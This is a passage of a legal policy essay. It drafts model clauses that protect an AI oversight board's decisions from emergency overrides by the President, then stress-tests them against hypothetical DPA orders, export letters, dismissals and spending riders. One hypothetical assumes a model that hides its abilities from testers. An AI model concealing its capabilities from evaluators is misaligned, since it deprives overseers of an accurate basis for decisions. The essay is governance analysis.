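> (b) To "override" a decision means to alter, suspend, delay, disregard or defeat it, or to prevent a person from doing what the Board has approved, whatever the purpose of the action.
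> (c) The authorities in subsection (a) include the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Defense Production Act of 1950, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, section 2808 of title 10, United States Code, and the laws that let the Department of Defense exclude suppliers. Leaving an authority off this list does not make it available.
> (d) This section does not apply to an order under section 5, to a criminal investigation, or to a measure that treats AI developers and other businesses alike.

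The general words come before the list because of *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), which the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* describes. The law in that case mentioned customs and excise officers and then "any other law enforcement officer". Four justices would have read the last phrase narrowly and said Congress could have avoided the problem by putting the general term first.

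The list begins with "include" alone. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) calls "includes, but is not limited to" redundant, and warns that using it in some places could make a list that follows a plain "includes" elsewhere look complete.

> **Section 3. Exclusive means.** (a) Only the Board may authorize an activity described in section 1.
> (b) No other law, whenever Congress enacted or extended it, authorizes or requires such an activity unless Congress enacts it after this Act and it refers to this section and names the training run or system. A law does not meet this test by providing money.
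> (c) Section 707 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 does not excuse a violation of section 1.

Subsection (b) closes the exception for "other law" that the government used to get around the 1978 surveillance act. The word "extended" keeps the government from treating each renewal of the Defense Production Act (DPA) as a newer law. Without subsection (c), section 707 of the DPA would shield a company from the penalty in section 1 if it obeyed a DPA order.

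> **Section 4. National emergencies.** Title II of the National Emergencies Act is amended by adding at the end: "Sec. 203. A national emergency does not make any power available to override a decision of the AGI Oversight Board. If an official uses such a power anyway, the action ends at the time set by section 7 of the AGI Oversight Act. This section supersedes sections 201 and 202 to the extent that they allow a longer period."

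This wording satisfies the express-reference rule in the National Emergencies Act (NEA) and leaves the NEA's other limits in place. It names the AGI Oversight Act in full because "this Act" would mean the NEA. As the House Office of the Legislative Counsel explains, words that Congress inserts into an older law become part of that law.

> **Section 5. Power to stop.** (a) If the Secretary of Homeland Security finds in writing that a covered training run or system is causing or is about to cause severe harm, the Secretary may order the developer to slow, restrict, suspend or shut down the run or system.
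> (b) The order may not authorize or require anything that section 1 forbids, or let the government copy, move or use the system's weights.
> (c) The order ends after seven days unless the Board confirms it.

The milder options resemble those in the AI Kill Switch Act, which include throttling a system or disabling one capability. Under that bill, the secretary would also consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, which would be a sensible addition to the model clauses.

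The Board confirms the order so that the president can't extend it alone. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, did the opposite in its 2024 model bill. The bill's emergency powers would have lapsed after two months unless the president approved them, according to Green-Lowe's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*.

> **Section 6. Notice.** (a) An override, or an order under section 5, has no legal effect until the official delivers written notice to the Board, to the leaders of both parties in each House, to the House Committees on Energy and Commerce, Armed Services, and Intelligence, and to the Senate Committees on Commerce, Armed Services, and Intelligence.
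> (b) The notice must identify the developer, any Board decision the action affects, and the law the official is using. Secrets may go in a classified annex.
> (c) An official who orders a person to begin, continue or resume a training run must deliver the notice at least 72 hours before the order takes effect. For any other order, the official must send full reasons within 24 hours.

The government has long been able to send urgent warnings this quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an alert system from 1959 that, in its first year, cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The law on covert action lets a president limit notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. The model text leaves out that option because the eight leaders couldn't prepare a vote without discussing the secret with their colleagues.

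> **Section 7. Expiry.** (a) An override ends 240 hours after the official signs it unless a joint resolution approving it has become law. No rule of either House affects this period.
> (b) An official may not override the same decision again, or override another decision that refuses substantially the same run.
> (c) Sections 6 and 7 do not authorize an override. A resolution of approval lifts sections 1 through 3 for the override it names, but gives the official no other power.
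> (d) The end of an override does not end a lawsuit about it or excuse a penalty.

Without subsection (c), a government lawyer could argue that a law ending overrides after ten days permits them until then. Under a similar rule in the ARTICLE ONE Act, a vote to approve an emergency grants the president no statutory authority. Like subsection (d), the Act also preserves pending lawsuits and penalties when an emergency ends, but a court could still dismiss a case if no live dispute remained.

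> **Section 8. Lawsuits.** (a) A person injured by an override or by a violation of section 1, including a developer, customer, competitor or State, may sue the officials or companies responsible in the United States District Court for the District of Columbia.
> (b) Filing the suit suspends any training run that the Board has refused or halted.
> (c) Any other override ends seven days after the suit begins unless the court has upheld it.
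> (d) The court shall set aside an override made without the required notice, even if the official could repeat it with notice.

The statute must state the right to sue explicitly because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, courts are now unlikely to infer one from a law that merely protects someone. Subsection (c) sets a seven-day deadline because most overrides would expire on the tenth day, before a 14-day deadline arrived.

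> **Section 9. Severability.** (a) If a court holds that any provision of this Act, or its application to anyone, is invalid, the rest of the Act stays in force.
> (b) If a court holds that Congress may not limit the removal of the Board's members, or the President removes a member without cause, any approval the Board grants afterward takes effect only when Congress approves it by joint resolution.

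Drafters disagree about whether severability clauses are worth including. The Pennsylvania Code's *Severability clause* tells state drafters to leave them out, because a general statute already makes every Pennsylvania law severable. The Institute for Policy Integrity notes that the Supreme Court has called them "an aid merely; not an inexorable command". In 2020, however, Chief Justice Roberts remarked that "boilerplate is boilerplate for a reason" and relied on one to save the rest of the law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

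The bill's findings could undo this protection. Congress had called the insurance requirement in the Affordable Care Act "essential", and in 2018 a federal judge in Texas cited that word when he held the whole act invalid. The Supreme Court later dismissed the case because the challengers had no standing. A finding that the Board's independence is "essential" would invite the same argument, so the sponsors should make that point in speeches rather than in the bill.

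### An order to resume a halted run

Suppose the Board halts a run because the model has started hiding its abilities from testers. A Chinese laboratory then announces a stronger system. The president declares a national emergency, and the Pentagon uses the DPA to order the finished model from the company.

The declaration adds little, since the DPA doesn't require one. The exclusion clause names the DPA and applies whatever the order's purpose, so it would still apply if the Pentagon said it only wanted a better model. The exclusive-means clause prevents the company from treating the order as another form of approval. The company would also owe up to $20 million a day for resuming, whereas willfully disobeying a valid DPA order carries a fine of at most $10,000 or up to a year in prison. On financial grounds, the company would probably do better to obey the Board, but its executives might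 worry more about prison.

The government's best argument is that the rival's lead is a military threat and that the Constitution doesn't let Congress stop the commander in chief from meeting it. This looks weak against a statute that expressly forbids the order, after the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in *Youngstown*. The automatic suspension is more vulnerable, because the one the Court upheld in *Miller v. French* applied only to court orders.

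If the suspension is valid, a competitor could stop the run by filing a complaint during the 72 hours of notice. If a court strikes down the suspension, the competitor would need an ordinary injunction, which took Anthropic 17 days in its case over the February 2026 ban. A final ruling could take two months to a year.

If a training run needs only four more days, a cooperative company and an official who ignores the notice rule could still finish it before anyone else finds out. The company would then owe $80 million, which it might be willing to pay for the model. An inspector at the data center would help more than any change in the wording.

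### An export letter against an approved model

In the second emergency, the Board has approved a model for public release. A week later, the Commerce Department tells the developer to get a license before any foreigner can use the model, much as the department told Anthropic in June 2026.

The exclusion clause names the export-control law and covers actions that prevent a company from doing what the Board has approved. If severe harm is about to happen, the homeland security secretary can use the stop power, and the Board then has a week to decide whether to continue the order.

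The department would reply that the Board had judged only the model's safety, while the letter dealt with foreign access, a separate question of foreign policy. That is a fairly good argument if the approval doesn't mention foreign users, so the Board should state in each approval who may use the model and where.

The developer would probably obey the letter even if it believed the letter had no legal effect. Violating export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would risk that on an untested clause. They would more likely take the model offline, sue, and wait for the letter to expire.

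Access to Anthropic's models returned on July 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Under the model clauses, the letter would have expired on June 22, or on June 19 if Anthropic had sued the day it arrived and the court had not upheld it.

That still leaves an approved model offline for a week or more. The text also does not help a developer that privately agrees to withdraw its model.

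### A board without a quorum

If the president dismisses three of the five members for refusing a run, the remaining two can't approve anything, because section 1 requires four votes. The ban stays in force without any action by the Board or a court.

The dismissed members would have little hope of returning after *Trump v. Slaughter*, and even that ruling came about 15 months after the dismissals in that case. If the president appoints replacements, the fallback in section 9 requires Congress to approve their decisions to allow a run. The government would argue that this punishes the president for using a constitutional power. If a court agreed, a new majority could approve the run without Congress as soon as the Senate confirmed enough members, which might take only a few months.

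A developer waiting for a decision could bring a separate challenge, claiming that Congress never meant for vacancies to result in a ban on AI development. That would be hard to argue, since a vacancy is not approval under the statute's text. But a judge might be uncomfortable with a licensing law under which nobody can get a license, and Congress might come under pressure to repeal it.

The case also reveals a gap in Section 5, which lets a stop order lapse after seven days unless the Board confirms it. A board without a quorum can't confirm it, so a dangerous model could go back online because the president had dismissed the people who would have kept it off. Letting the district court confirm the order when the Board can't would fix this.

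The other gap is that earlier approvals would remain valid and nobody could withdraw them, so a developer with a broad approval would have a large advantage over one still waiting. Limiting each approval to a year would reduce the problem.

Enforcement would depend on competitors and states, because the attorney general answers to the president. The automatic suspension covers only runs that the Board has refused or halted. If a company started a run that the Board had never considered, a competitor would need an injunction, which might take two or three weeks.

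### A line in a spending bill

In the last emergency, Congress passes a long spending law after a serious cyberattack. One line gives the Energy Department $5 billion for "the national AGI project, notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Board has already refused to approve the project's next training run.

The money would be legally available. House rules let a member object to an appropriation that no earlier law has authorized, but if nobody objects or the House waives the rule, the appropriation is valid once enacted, according to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. The dispute would be over whether the appropriation also permits the run.

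It does not under the exclusive-means clause, because it neither refers to section 3 nor names the run. A judge could also give effect to both laws, because the department could spend the money on chips, staff and any run the Board approves, and ask the Board to reconsider the run it refused.

The government would answer that one Congress can't bind the next, citing *Marcello v. Bonds* and the Justice Department's opinion that Congress had approved the Kosovo campaign by paying for it. Those arguments are only moderately strong if the appropriation funds a project in general terms. They would be much stronger if it funded "the training run that the Board refused on May 3", even if it never mentioned section 3, because Congress would then have made a decision about that run, and a judge would probably respect it.

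Filing a suit would suspend the refused run that day. The government would argue that the spending law had overridden the suspension too, so the court would have to interpret the line within days. If the court lifted the suspension, the run could finish long before an appeal.

The biggest weakness here is that members may vote on a spending bill without reading the line. The text gives the Board no right to see these bills in advance, and such a right would be hard to enforce inside Congress.

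| Emergency | Main clauses | Government's best argument | What remains exposed | Time to relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA order to resume a halted run | Exclusion; exclusive means; automatic suspension | Congress can't stop the commander in chief from meeting a military threat | A nearly finished run and a cooperative company | The day of the suit; about two and a half weeks if the suspension fails |
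| Export letter against an approved model | Exclusion; notice; expiry | Foreign access is a separate question from safety | About a week offline; private agreements to withdraw a model | Seven days after a suit, or ten days after the letter |
| Dismissal of members | Approval by four votes; fallback in section 9 | The fallback punishes a constitutional power | Old approvals; stop orders that nobody can confirm | None needed for the ban itself; two or three weeks to stop a violation |
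| Spending "notwithstanding any other provision of law" | Exclusive means; automatic suspension | A later Congress has approved the run by funding it | A line that names the run | The day of the suit, if the suspension holds |

### When the shield blocks a needed response

The text is meant to obstruct a president, and sometimes the president will be right. If only a refused model could stop an attack on power companies, the president would have to persuade four members of the Board or both houses of Congress. Congress might take weeks. Board members on call could decide sooner, but section 1 would still require four votes.

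Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a more flexible approach. Its regulator would set binding standards, but the government could use a "residual emergency authority" to intervene when an imminent threat went beyond those standards, subject to prompt court review. This authority would be easier to use than section 5 against an unforeseen danger, but it would also give a president more room to call something an imminent threat.

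The exclusion clause is probably too broad in one respect. Suppose the Board approves a model for sale, and intelligence agencies then learn that a customer is passing it to a foreign military. The Commerce Department couldn't use export controls to stop this, and the homeland security secretary couldn't use section 5 unless severe harm was about to happen. Sales would remain lawful until the Board acted. The statute should let the Commerce Department ask the Board for export conditions at any time and require the Board to answer within a day or two.

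Officials can also stop a safe model by mistake. A second model bill from the Center for AI Policy (2025) would compensate innocent parties after the government intervenes in an AI emergency. Adding compensation to section 5 would be fair to developers and make officials more careful, though it might make them hesitate when they should act.

### What courts might strike down

The limits on dismissal are the most likely to fail, followed by the fallback that a dismissal triggers and the automatic suspension of a president's order. The Board could lose all three and still have the ban, the exclusion clause and the right to sue.

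Free speech challenges are a less obvious risk to the statute. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if a court treated releasing a model as speech, they expect it would accept an approval system with proper procedural safeguards. They are less confident about classifying AI research, because courts would presume such a restriction unconstitutional. A drafter should therefore let the Board control training and release but not the publication of research.

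But the ban that stays in force without a quorum weakens that defense. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the Supreme Court rejected a city's licensing scheme for sexually oriented businesses partly because the scheme set no effective deadline for deciding applications. If releasing a model counts as speech, an AI law that lets applications wait forever might have the same defect. Congress could require a court to hear delayed applications for release, while keeping the absolute ban for training runs.

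Severability can also produce a law that Congress would never have passed. If a court struck down the exclusion clause and kept section 5, the government would gain a new power to stop models and keep all its old powers. The Congressional Research Service describes the remedy, an inseverability clause, under which one part of a law falls if another does. Tying section 5 to the exclusion clause in section 2 would give the government a reason not to challenge that clause. But if the government challenged it and won, a useful emergency power would be lost too, so the sponsors would have to decide whether that worried them more than section 5 surviving without the exclusion clause.

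### Passing the bill

Much weaker bills have already struggled to pass. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) as defunct. The bill would have created a safety review office and banned deploying risky models.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, relies on disclosure and private auditors. It would not require companies to get government approval before deploying a model, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI still opposed it within hours of its release. This shows how quickly a coalition on AI can split, but it doesn't prove that a binding board would do worse, because some of the opposition may have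 come from people who wanted a stronger bill.

The shield would add opponents. Developers might accept a regulator but object to letting competitors file lawsuits that can suspend a run the same day. Members who support the president would dislike the limits on emergency powers, and members worried about China would dislike any law that lets a board delay a military project. The president would probably veto the bill because it is written largely to restrain presidential power.

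Combining the devices also involves more committees, because the text deals with defense production, sanctions, export controls, telecommunications, military construction, the courts and the NEA. Sponsors could involve fewer committees by shortening the list in section 2 and relying on the section's general words, but a judge would then have to decide whether those words cover powers such as those in the DPA, a question the list was supposed to settle.
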